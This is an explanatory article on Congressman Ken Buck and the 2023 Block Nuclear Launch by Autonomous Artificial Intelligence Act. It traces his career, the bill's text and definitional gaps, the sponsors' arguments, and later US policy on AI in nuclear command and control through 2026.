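# Ken Buck and the bill to keep autonomous AI from launching nuclear weapons

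## Ken Buck's career and the rules on nuclear launch in 2023

Ken Buck is an American lawyer and Republican politician who represented Colorado's 4th congressional district in the US House from January 2015 to March 2024. In April 2023, he joined two Democrats, Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, in introducing the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the House. The bill would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapons system not under meaningful human control. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the Senate. Neither chamber passed it.

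The Pentagon said it already followed a policy of keeping people involved in any use of nuclear weapons, and the bill's sponsors wanted Congress to make that policy law. Buck's earlier career helps explain why a small-government conservative thought this was worth a law, as do the rules themselves and who had the power to change them.

### Prosecutor and congressman

Buck was born in Ossining, New York, in 1959, and earned a degree from Princeton and then a law degree from the University of Wyoming. In 1986 he went to work for Dick Cheney, then a Wyoming congressman, on the House investigation of the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. He next spent about fifteen years as a federal prosecutor, mostly in Colorado, where he rose to run the criminal division of the US Attorney's Office.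 He then worked as an executive at a construction company. Voters in Weld County, north of Denver, elected him district attorney in 2004, 2008 and 2012, according to *About Ken Buck*, a profile from Creators, the syndicate that carries his newspaper column.

In 2010 Buck ran for the US Senate as a Tea Party conservative. He won the Republican primary by 52% to 48% and lost the general election to the Democrat Michael Bennet by 29,896 votes out of nearly 1.8 million. He began a second Senate campaign for the 2014 election but withdrew after Representative Cory Gardner entered the race. He ran for Gardner's House seat instead and won it with 65% of the vote. Lieu entered the House in the same class, and The Durango Herald reported that each man served as president of his party's freshmen.

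In the House, Buck joined the Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, and made federal debt his main issue. He sat on the Judiciary Committee and on Foreign Affairs, one of the two committees to which the House later referred the nuclear bill. In 2021 he was one of 49 House Republicans who voted to repeal the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq, and in 2023 he voted for a resolution directing President Biden to pull American troops out of Syria. Both measures would have narrowed what a president could do with the military without new approval from Congress. But Buck did not always vote for such limits. He voted against the fiscal year 2021 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which that year limited a president's power to withdraw troops from Afghanistan.

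### A Republican critic of Big Tech

Buck became known in Washington for his work on antitrust. In June 2019 the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, under its Democratic chairman David Cicilline, began investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. The staff reviewed about 1.3 million documents and heard from 240 market participants and technology employees. In October 2020 the Democratic majority published a 450-page report. It called for an overhaul of antitrust law and a presumption against mergers and acquisitions by the largest platforms, according to The Washington Times (2020).

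Republicans split over how to respond to the tech antitrust report. Jim Jordan of Ohio led a report on what he saw as the platforms' bias against conservatives, such as Twitter's fact-checks of President Trump's claims about mail-in voting. He proposed weakening Section 230, the law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post. *GOP lawmakers push counter-proposals to tech antitrust report* (Axios, 2020) describes both Jordan's report and a separate response from Buck, who found much more common ground with the Democrats.

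In *The Third Way*, which three other Republicans also signed, Buck (2020) called many of the majority's factual findings "undeniable". He agreed that the four companies had used monopoly power to act as gatekeepers, buy up young rivals and favor their own products. He backed more money for enforcement, comparing the two federal antitrust agencies' combined budget of $510 million with a technology sector worth about $2 trillion. He was also open to a narrow rule letting people move their data between platforms, much as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers.

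The largest change Buck wanted was to merger law. To stop a dominant company from buying a startup on the ground that the startup might have become a competitor, an agency had to prove that the startup would probably have entered the market, that few others could have, and that its entry would have significantly reduced the dominant company's power. Buck thought courts had made that burden nearly impossible to meet. By his count, the platforms had made roughly 750 acquisitions in two decades, and the agencies had let the vast majority through without scrutiny.

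He disagreed with the Democrats over remedies. He opposed breaking up the companies the way Glass-Steagall had separated banking businesses, opposed opening them to more class actions, and warned against creating a new regulatory agency. He wanted "the scalpel of antitrust, rather than the chainsaw of regulation." He also faulted the majority for ignoring the suppression of conservative speech, which he attributed to monopoly. That argument let him present antitrust to Republicans as a way to address their complaints about suppressed speech.

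Buck became the subcommittee's senior Republican in 2021, after conservative activists pressed for him to get the post. He and Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, introduced the House version of the Open App Markets Act, which would have stopped the largest companies from favoring their own apps on their own platforms. Most of the major bills he backed with Democrats failed. The only one to pass the House was a measure to give state attorneys general some of the procedural advantages the federal government has in antitrust cases, which passed in September 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top Big Tech critic snubbed for key House panel*. That year he was also one of 39 Republicans who voted for a package that included higher filing fees for large mergers. Jordan had opposed the fees, saying they would give the Biden administration money to "target conservatives", a claim Buck disputed,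 according to The New Republic.

Buck's quarrel with party leaders was public by March 2022. When a House Republican task force previewed its technology policies that month, he complained in *Buck Criticizes Big Tech Censorship and Data Task Force Findings* (Buck, 2022) that it had mostly left out antitrust reform, "the most important element in the battle against Big Tech".

Buck's antitrust work set him back in January 2023. Republicans had just won the House, and he was the natural choice to chair the antitrust subcommittee. Jordan, now chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, instead chose Thomas Massie of Kentucky, a libertarian who had not sat on the subcommittee and had voted against legislation to tighten antitrust enforcement on the platforms. Buck told Fox News that he was "disappointed, but not surprised" and that taking antitrust off the table was a mistake. Jordan's spokesman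 replied that nothing was off the table and that Massie would work harder than anyone to hold the companies accountable. The American Prospect (2023) reported that Massie soon renamed the panel the Subcommittee on the Administrative State, Regulatory Reform, and Antitrust.

Buck kept working with Democrats after losing the antitrust subcommittee chairmanship. In February 2023, he and Cicilline formed a Congressional Antitrust Caucus to continue pursuing their bills (The Washington Times, 2023). The nuclear bill followed less than three months later. Losing the chairmanship did not directly affect that bill, since antitrust subcommittees do not handle weapons, but Democrats already knew Buck as a Republican they could approach about technology.

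His departure from Congress had more to do with the 2020 election. In October 2023 he refused to support Jordan for Speaker, citing Jordan's stance on that election and on the attack on the Capitol. The following month he announced that he would not run again and accused Republican leaders of lying to the country about a stolen election. He resigned on March 22, 2024, days after the Freedom Caucus expelled him. Some records wrongly show him serving into 2025, including *BUCK, Kenneth Robert (1959-)*, his entry in Voteview's database of congressional votes.

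Buck has since set up a consulting business. In the fall of 2024, he held a fellowship at the University of Chicago and taught a seminar, *Defining Threats to Democracy*, at its Institute of Politics. He does not seem to have kept up an interest in AI. His four syndicated columns of October 2026 were about a Greenpeace lawsuit, patriotism in sports, French debt and religion, and none of the opinion pieces he has written for the Washington Examiner since resigning mentions AI in its title.

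### Who can order a nuclear launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. No law requires the agreement of Congress, the vice president or the secretary of defense. A president would normally consult senior advisers, but none of them has a veto. This authority rests on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief and on practice going back to Harry Truman. The Cold War added a reason to keep the decision with one person. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less, so a president who wanted to fire land-based missiles before an attack destroyed them might have only minutes to decide.

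The president can order a nuclear launch only through nuclear command and control, the large organization of people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, advise the president, and transmit and carry out a launch order. Satellites and ground radars detect a missile launch, and officers judge whether the signal is real. They brief the president, whose prepared strike options are in a briefcase that a military aide keeps nearby. To give an order, the president proves his or her identity with a code. A command center then sends a short encrypted message to crews on submarines, at bomber bases and in underground missile control posts. The crews check the message against their own codes before they act.

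AI could enter this chain at several points, with different risks at each. A system that fired missiles by itself would remove people from the final step. One that sorted warning data or ranked the president's options would leave the decision to the president but influence what the president believed. False alarms have also happened without AI. In September 1983, Soviet warning equipment indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that they were not. If he had reported the alarm as genuine, a person would still have made the final decision, but based on false information.

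### The rules in April 2023

The rule that most directly addressed this problem was one sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's published statement of US nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep, in all cases, "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The promise covers the warnings and advice given to the president ("informing") as well as the crews' work in carrying out the decision ("executing"). It doesn't specify which actions are critical or how much the person in the loop has to do. An officer who checks a computer's warning against separate evidence is in the loop, but a loose reading would also include one who approves it in a few seconds because there is no time to do more.

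Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons systems, covers much more than nuclear arms. The department first issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, three months before Buck and his colleagues introduced their bill. In June 2026 the Pentagon ordered it rewritten. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A ship's defensive gun that tracks and fires on incoming missiles on its own after a sailor has switched it to automatic fits that definition, but a missile that flies to coordinates a person chose beforehand does not, however sophisticated its guidance. The directive allowed autonomous weapons but required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required senior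 officials to review many new systems before development and again before fielding.

Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. In its final report, delivered in March 2021, the commission, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the United States to "clearly and publicly affirm existing U.S. policy" that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The commissioners assumed the policy existed but thought Washington had not stated it plainly enough to ask rivals to match it. The posture review largely met the domestic part of that advice. In February 2023 the State Department addressed the international part by issuing a political declaration on military AI, under which states should keep human control over actions critical to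 nuclear decisions. Neither Russia nor China had made a matching commitment when Buck's bill appeared.

### What it takes to change a policy or a law

None of these documents was a statute. The commission could only make recommendations, and it had closed by the end of 2021. The State Department's declaration set out what governments should do, but it did not legally bind even those that endorsed it.

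The posture review and the directive mattered more in practice, because officials and officers work under them every day, but the executive branch could replace either one without a vote in Congress. A new administration usually writes its own posture review (the one before 2022 came out in 2018, under President Trump) and can drop a sentence from the previous version without explaining why. A president can also depart from a published posture between reviews. Changing the directive requires drafting and consultation inside the Pentagon, then the signature of the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, both of whom answer to the president. Even without a rewrite, the deputy secretary could waive the directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need.

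The promise to keep a human in the loop covered how the military would inform and carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, but the president could withdraw that promise.

A law is much harder to make or undo than an administration's own policy. The House and Senate must pass the same text, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Repealing a law requires the same process, again in public. The protection is not absolute, because presidents of both parties have signed defense laws while declaring that particular provisions intrude on their powers as commander in chief. Still, an administration that wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons would have to persuade Congress to change the law or openly defy it, whereas under the 2023 rules it needed only to revise its own documents.

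The bill's sponsors said in their press release that the Pentagon already had the right policy, and they presented the bill as a safeguard against "any future change in policy". The blog Colorado Pols reprinted the release in *Buck Co-Sponsors Anti-Skynet Bill And We're Okay With That* (2023).

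## What the bill says and Buck's case for it

H.R. 2894, the bill that Lieu, Buck and Beyer filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, has four short sections: a title, nine findings, a sense of Congress and a funding prohibition. Only the funding prohibition, which takes up less than a page, would have been legally binding. Its scope depends on the definitions of "autonomous weapons system" and "meaningful human control".

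### Findings and sense of Congress

Findings explain Congress's reasons for a law but don't require anyone to do anything. Courts sometimes consult them when a law's wording is unclear. Four of the findings in H.R. 2894 repeat earlier official statements: the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, the commitment in the Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop, the AI commission's advice and the State Department's declaration.

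The other five findings make a legal and moral argument. They list the effects of a large nuclear war, from millions of deaths to failed harvests, and cite international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in wartime. One quotes a 2021 report in which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that robots "lack the compassion, empathy, mercy, and judgment" to treat people humanely. Another quotes a rule against excessive harm to civilians from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The rule is a poor fit because the convention does not cover nuclear arms and the rule comes from a part about mines and booby traps. The last finding is that humanitarian law makes human control and human legal judgment essential in nuclear command and control.

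In the sense of Congress, members would have declared that autonomous nuclear weapons outside meaningful human control cannot comply with humanitarian law, and that any decision to launch a nuclear weapon "should not be made by artificial intelligence". This is the bill's plainest statement of purpose, but it would have had no legal force. The funding prohibition does not mention artificial intelligence. It would have applied equally to a machine-learning system and to a simple circuit that fires when a sensor trips, if either met the definition of an autonomous weapons system.

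### The funding prohibition

The funding prohibition would have barred spending federal money to use an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. It covers "any fiscal year", so Congress would not have had to renew it the way it renews restrictions in annual spending laws.

Congress often legislates on military matters by restricting funds because the Constitution gives it control of federal spending, while the president commands the armed forces. In 1973, for example, it ended American bombing in Cambodia by cutting off the money.

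The prohibition covers only use. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, applies to the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" of weapons with autonomous functions. The bill's drafters borrowed a definition from the directive but not that list. Under the bill, the Pentagon could lawfully have designed, bought and tested a fully automatic launch system and kept it ready. The narrower scope may have made the bill easier to support for members who wanted military research to continue.

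It is unclear whether switching the system on would have counted as use. The section's heading uses the word "deploy", and the directive's definition describes what a weapon can do "once activated". Both suggest that use begins when the military connects the system to live missiles and leaves it running. But the prohibition concerns money spent to use a system "to launch" a weapon, which could mean the launch alone. The difference matters because the prohibition could only have worked before a launch, by giving military lawyers and budget officials a reason to refuse to put the system into service.

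### Autonomy and control

The bill uses the definition of "autonomous weapons system" in Directive 3000.09 "as in effect on the date of the enactment". Because that date was fixed, later editions of the directive would not have affected the law, and the Pentagon could not have narrowed it by rewriting its own glossary.

Markey's Senate version, S. 1394, contains the same clause. AGORA's copy, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), includes a finding that cites the directive's outdated 2012 edition. The error would have made no difference because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new edition kept the old definition, except that it dropped "human" before "operator" and separately defined an operator as a person.

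Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularized the bill's other key term, "meaningful human control", in the 2010s. The directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use. A system must meet every part of that definition to be exempt from the prohibition.

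The two definitions seem to mean that an autonomous weapons system cannot be under meaningful human control. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which seems incompatible with a person controlling the selection and engagement of targets. On that reading, the words "not subject to meaningful human control" add nothing, and the bill bars all autonomous weapons systems from any part in a nuclear launch.

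There are two ways to give the words some effect. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, and it recognizes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Suppose a system can choose and attack targets alone, but its crew runs it in a mode where they choose every target. It is still autonomous under that definition, but it is also under human control. The bill would allow its use, which seems sensible.

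More troublingly, an administration could argue that the power to override a weapon amounts to control. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so the bill would then permit an autonomous system that picks targets and launches unless somebody stops it in time. The sponsors almost certainly didn't want that, and "control of the selection" of targets more naturally means choosing them than failing to object. But the bill does not define "control", and officials working for the president would have been the first to interpret it.

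### Three test cases

Three invented systems show where the prohibition would and would not have applied.

A hypothetical system could connect the Pentagon's warning satellites and radars to its missiles, with software that launches them without human approval when the signals cross a threshold. If the software also chose the targets, the bill would plainly bar the system, because no person would control the targets or the timing.

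The answer is less certain if the software only decides when to fire at targets that military planners chose years earlier. This version is more realistic, since planners prepare nuclear strike options in advance. The directive has a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, for weapons meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that such a weapon may automate. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that a machine that starts a nuclear war on its own is semi-autonomous, and so outside the prohibition, if it fires only at targets people chose. That classification would also exempt it from the senior review that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons.

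A good reply to this argument is that the directive allows the semi-autonomous label only if operators retain control over the choice of targets, and planners who finished a list years ago are not operators. The bill's title and its sense of Congress also make the sponsors' aim obvious. A neutral judge would probably accept this reply, but the bill's wording does not guarantee it. The wording is weak because it borrows a definition meant for ordinary battlefield weapons, where the main worry is that a machine will pick the wrong target, while the bigger worry with nuclear weapons is that a machine will decide to launch at all.

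The bill would probably allow software that only proposes targets, if a person must approve them before any attack. Its prohibition applies only to autonomous weapons systems, and software that cannot attack without approval is not one because it does not "select and engage" targets by itself. The directive likewise treats "cuing potential targets to operators" as a semi-autonomous function.

That answer becomes doubtful if the same system also has a mode in which it can fire on its own. It would then count as autonomous, and its legality would depend on whether approval gives a person control over the selection of targets. An officer who studies each target and rejects some has that control, but it is much harder to say that of an officer who has ten seconds to accept a list of two hundred. The bill sets no minimum for the person's time or information, and it does not require that the person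 have any alternative.

In the last case, software that analyzes warning data wrongly reports an incoming attack. The president believes the report and orders a launch, and crews carry out the order. The bill would not have barred the use of that software, because the directive covers only weapon systems and this software neither chooses targets nor fires at them. People make every decision, but they rely on false information. The posture review's promise was broader here because it also covered the warnings a president receives. The sponsors quoted that promise in their findings but wrote only part of it into the funding prohibition. They overstated the bill's effect in their press release, which Framingham Source published, by describing it as a measure to "codify the Department's existing policy".

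### From introduction to expiry

Lieu introduced H.R. 2894 on April 26, 2023, with Buck and Beyer as the original cosponsors. The House sent it to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees. It eventually had 25 cosponsors, 20 Democrats and five Republicans. LegiScan's *US HB2894* (2023) lists the Republicans as Buck, Alexander Mooney of West Virginia, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Zachary Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York. The Democrats included both Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib, who are on the left, and Chrissy Houlahan and Seth Moulton, who are military veterans.

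Markey introduced S. 1394 on May 1, and the Senate sent it to its Armed Services Committee. The bill's three cosponsors were Jeff Merkley of Oregon, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Bernie Sanders of Vermont, none of them Republicans.

Buck told a reporter he was optimistic that the bill would pass the House with strong support from both parties. Neither chamber acted on the bill after referring it to committee. BillTrack50's *HR2894* (2023) records the House bill as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended.

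Lieu also tried to add a human-control requirement to the NDAA, which members often use for smaller measures because Congress reliably passes it. His June 2023 proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (Lieu, 2023), would have required the secretary of defense to ensure meaningful human control over the launch of any nuclear weapon. Unlike H.R. 2894, which limited spending, the amendment gave the secretary a direct order, and it applied whether or not the system launching the weapon was autonomous. It kept the bill's definition of meaningful human control, including control over the time of use. The amendment would therefore have closed the gap for software that fires at a fixed list of targets, because labeling that software "semi-autonomous" would no longer have exempted it.

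On July 10 Lieu submitted a revised version in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* that dropped the definition of meaningful human control. The secretary would still have had to ensure such control, but would have had much more freedom to decide what it meant.

Fox News named Ciscomani, Nunn, Houlahan, Moulton, Tlaib and Beyer as the amendment's backers, but not Buck. Lieu's amendment was one of more than 1,300 proposed, and it was not among the first 290 that the Rules Committee cleared for the House floor. That list, in the House Rules Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, included four amendments from Buck. One dealt with fragmentation among the Pentagon's many AI offices. The others concerned F-35 parts, the disposal of military equipment and predictive maintenance.

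In September, Lieu proposed a one-sentence amendment to the annual defense spending bill that barred using the bill's funds "to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control" (Lieu, 2023, *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported*). It also covered every nuclear weapon, but it defined no terms and applied only to money in that bill. Congress first enacted a policy on AI in nuclear command and control in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision.

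### Buck's case

Lieu asked Buck on the House floor whether he would be interested in a bill to ensure that AI could not launch nuclear weapons. Buck described the conversation to The Durango Herald and gave his fullest explanation of why he had agreed. He began with science-fiction films in which AI takes over and fights wars, a comparison he also made on Fox News, and then gave more practical reasons.

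Buck wanted to prevent accidents and to have "humans that are making responsible decisions" about nuclear weapons. He thought it made sense for a person to decide, and "probably more than one". In the sponsors' press release, he accepted that military AI "can be appropriate for enhancing national security purposes", but he called using it to launch nuclear weapons without a human chain of command "reckless, dangerous". He also thought Congress was late, telling Fox News that "AI is here" and that Congress had not been looking at it for long.

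The Pentagon had already promised to keep a human in the loop. Buck said the sponsors focused on making that a law because "some future administration could change a policy," but "they can't change a law without coming to Congress."

This is the best part of his case. Buck needed only to point out that a later president might see things differently, perhaps under pressure from a rival that had automated its own forces. He did not have to show that the Biden administration was careless or that anyone was planning an automatic launch system, or predict how good AI would become. If no administration ever wanted to automate launches, the law would have almost no downside, since it would forbid only what the military already said it would not do. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had stressed that the Pentagon "must and will always have a human in the loop". An administration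 that did change its mind would have to ask Congress first, which is a modest demand given that the decision could kill millions of people and nobody could reverse it. The argument also fits Buck's earlier votes to limit presidents' military powers in Iraq and Syria.

Buck wanted Congress to have the power to refuse a change in policy, but some other members proposed weaker remedies. In June 2023 Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, offered an NDAA amendment that would have required a briefing to Congress whenever the Pentagon changed Directive 3000.09. The amendment is listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023).

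The bill matched some of Buck's reasons better than others. It used the directive's definition as it stood on the date of enactment, which fit his argument about future administrations exactly. But the bill would have done little about accidents that begin with a false warning. It also did not require more than one person to take part in a launch, so a single officer who controlled the targets and timing would have satisfied its definition.

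### Lieu's and Markey's reasons

Lieu stressed the speed and uncertainty of AI development. In the press release he said that nobody yet knew what role AI would play in society, and that members of Congress had a duty of "responsible foresight" toward future generations. Unlike Buck, he also claimed that AI "can never be a substitute for human judgment" in launching nuclear weapons. Buck's argument is about who gets to change the rule, so it works even if AI judgment someday becomes excellent, while Lieu's statement would rule out changing it at all.

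Markey was more critical of the existing rules. The Durango Herald quoted him as saying that only "the thinnest protections" were in place and that the country needed new standards and protocols. That is hard to reconcile with his own office's press release, which presented the bill as a way to lock in existing Pentagon policy. The bill contained no new protocols. Markey also wanted people to make decisions about deadly force in general, "especially for our most dangerous weapons", so his concern extended to non-nuclear autonomous weapons. The findings about humanitarian law and robots' lack of mercy fit his view more closely than Buck's. Buck used neither argument in his statement or in his interviews with Fox News and The Durango Herald.

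In January 2025, after Buck had left Congress, Lieu introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which concerns a president's power to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does. Buck's case for the 2023 bill was narrower. He wanted people to decide whether to launch, and he left the president's authority to make that decision as it was.

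## Objections to the bill and what later policy shows

### Reception in 2023

The Council for a Livable World, an advocacy group that works to reduce nuclear arsenals, endorsed the bill on May 3, 2023. Its executive director, John Tierney, a former nine-term House member, urged his former colleagues in both parties to sign on to reduce the risk of a nuclear weapon "being launched by mistake". Tierney also credited the AI commission with recommending a human in the loop "at all stages of the nuclear launch process". His description was broader than the commission's advice, which concerned only who can authorize nuclear use, and broader than the bill, which left out warning systems.

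Even Colorado Pols, a blog usually hostile to Buck, approved of the bill. Its writers tried to scoff at it but found it "hard to see a problem with this". They joked about the *Terminator* films and didn't analyze the bill, so the post is better evidence of the bill's wide appeal than of its merits.

A more skeptical article on the website techyes, *Ai nuclear weapon launch ban bill markey lieu beyer buck*, quoted the promise in the Nuclear Posture Review and asked why anyone would introduce a bill against something the Pentagon already forbade. In Thalen's Daily Dot article, *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*, Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies called the risk of AI launching a nuclear weapon "generally overplayed", but thought a considered American approach could persuade adversaries to adopt similar policies. Nina Schick,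 who writes about generative AI, supported the bill but worried that talk of robots would distract lawmakers from AI products already affecting hundreds of millions of people.

None of these skeptics wanted a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but four years earlier two specialists in nuclear deterrence had proposed something close to that.

### Automation and warning time

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were cutting the time the United States would have to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. An enemy might believe it could kill the president or cut communications before any order went out, and so be tempted to strike first. They thought the country might need an AI system with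 "predetermined response decisions" that could act in time.

The paper's title refers to Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could send launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, Perimeter still left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

The argument has some force because deterrence depends on what an enemy believes. If the enemy is certain of retaliation, it doesn't attack and the machine is never used. On this view, the bill would have given up an option that a future president might need, and a public debate over repealing the law would have shown the enemy this weakness.

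Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He promoted almost every other military use of AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control, with good reason. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that an enemy cannot reliably find, so a president can wait longer than a few minutes and still be able to retaliate. An automatic system would also rely on the kind of warning data that has produced false alarms, with no officer like Stanislav Petrov to doubt it. If the main fear is that an attack would kill the president or cut communications, the military can build communications that survive an attack and prepare the president's successors to give orders. The bill would have allowed AI to help with both.

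Because of its borrowed definition, the bill might not even have blocked a dead hand that fired only at preselected targets.

Congress could ease the time pressure by letting the military take land-based missiles off high alert. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved in the opposite direction with a defense bill that reinforces an existing ban on lowering those missiles' alert level or deploying fewer than 400 of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). The same bill would bar AI from the launch decision but keep much of the time pressure that makes automation tempting.

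### Whether a policy is enough

The critics who called the bill redundant had a reasonable case in 2023. The Pentagon had already promised to keep a human in the loop, and no official was proposing to change that. A law would have given lawyers new definitions to argue over, and it might have led the public to think Congress had dealt with AI and nuclear risk. A president reckless enough to automate launches might also ignore a statute. Buck replied that a law would outlast a change of administration.

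The American commitment grew stronger at first. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI commission had urged Washington to seek such a commitment from China, and Stewart had hoped that American restraint would encourage one. The United States obtained it without passing the bill, so a statute was evidently not necessary. But the statement was not binding, provided no means of verification and did not include Russia, and Biden left office two months later.

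In December 2024 Congress enacted Section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* presented it as matching what Biden and Xi had agreed. The text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, gives the sense of Congress that AI offers opportunities, including to strengthen the security of communications and early warning networks, but calls for particular care. Its statement of policy is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the way weapons systems function, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

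Encode said that the provision kept final authorization for nuclear use "firmly under human control", and one of its vice presidents called it a turning point after a period with "zero laws" on AI in nuclear weapons systems. The first claim is harder to defend, because Section 1638 does not prohibit funding or order any official to act, and a court would probably treat "should" as guidance. Its wording on the human role is also narrower than that of the 2022 posture review, because it mentions only execution and leaves out the information a president receives. It assumes that the president decides, and it does not address a decision based on a computer's mistake.

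Section 1638 only partly achieves what Buck argued for. A president cannot repeal it without Congress, but an administration could act against it without clearly breaking the law, which is the problem Buck wanted to solve.

The Trump administration then reopened other rules on military AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the Pentagon cut the company off from government contracts and labeled it a supply chain risk, which started a long legal battle.

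The phrase "any lawful use" makes the difference between law and policy more important, because a supplier that can refuse only unlawful uses cannot hold the Pentagon to a promise made only in a policy document. A firm ban on AI launches would give a supplier grounds to refuse that use, but Section 1638 probably would not.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, ordering the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. As Buck had warned, the administration could reopen the directive without a vote in Congress.

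Even so, these events support Buck only in part. As Liang describes them, neither order dealt specifically with nuclear launch, and rewriting the directive is different from abandoning the promise to keep a human in the loop. Senior members of the administration have also expressed different views on military AI. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* quotes Hegseth as wanting models free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" and Vice President JD Vance as telling graduating Air Force cadets to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". But Buck's case needed only a government willing to revise its rules on its own, so the objection that the bill is redundant is weaker now than it was in 2023.

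### What a law should cover

A durable law could still address the wrong danger. The people who control nuclear weapons have strong reasons to keep the final decision for themselves, so software may be less likely to launch weapons on its own than to give a president misleading information. H.R. 2894 left out this second case, in which a president with ten minutes to act cannot check the software's work.

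People do defer to machines under pressure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, with crews formally in control, shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system's software.

The best reply is that a ban is the wrong way to regulate warning systems. The military has processed warning data by computer for decades, and better software could catch false alarms as well as cause them. Congress would struggle to write a ban that separated harmful analysis from useful analysis, and a bill that tried might never have attracted Buck or the four other Republicans who joined him. These points support a narrow ban on machine launches, but they leave the warning problem unsolved. A law could address it by regulating how the military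 tests and uses warning software. Three proposals from 2026 took different approaches to these questions.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113, in March to prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Her office wrote in *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) that the launch decision "should remain solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". It added that some choices should stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", a position closer to Lieu's in 2023 than to Buck's.

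S. 4113 also ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09 as "dated January 25, 2023". As in H.R. 2894, the fixed date would stop a later edition of the directive from changing the standard. S. 4113 would let the defense secretary waive its limits on certain autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further in June with S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute a launch or detonation. Unlike the ban in H.R. 2894, this one would apply whether or not the software is part of an autonomous weapons system, so it might cover a program that only proposes nuclear targets for an officer to approve. The 2023 bill would probably have allowed such a program.

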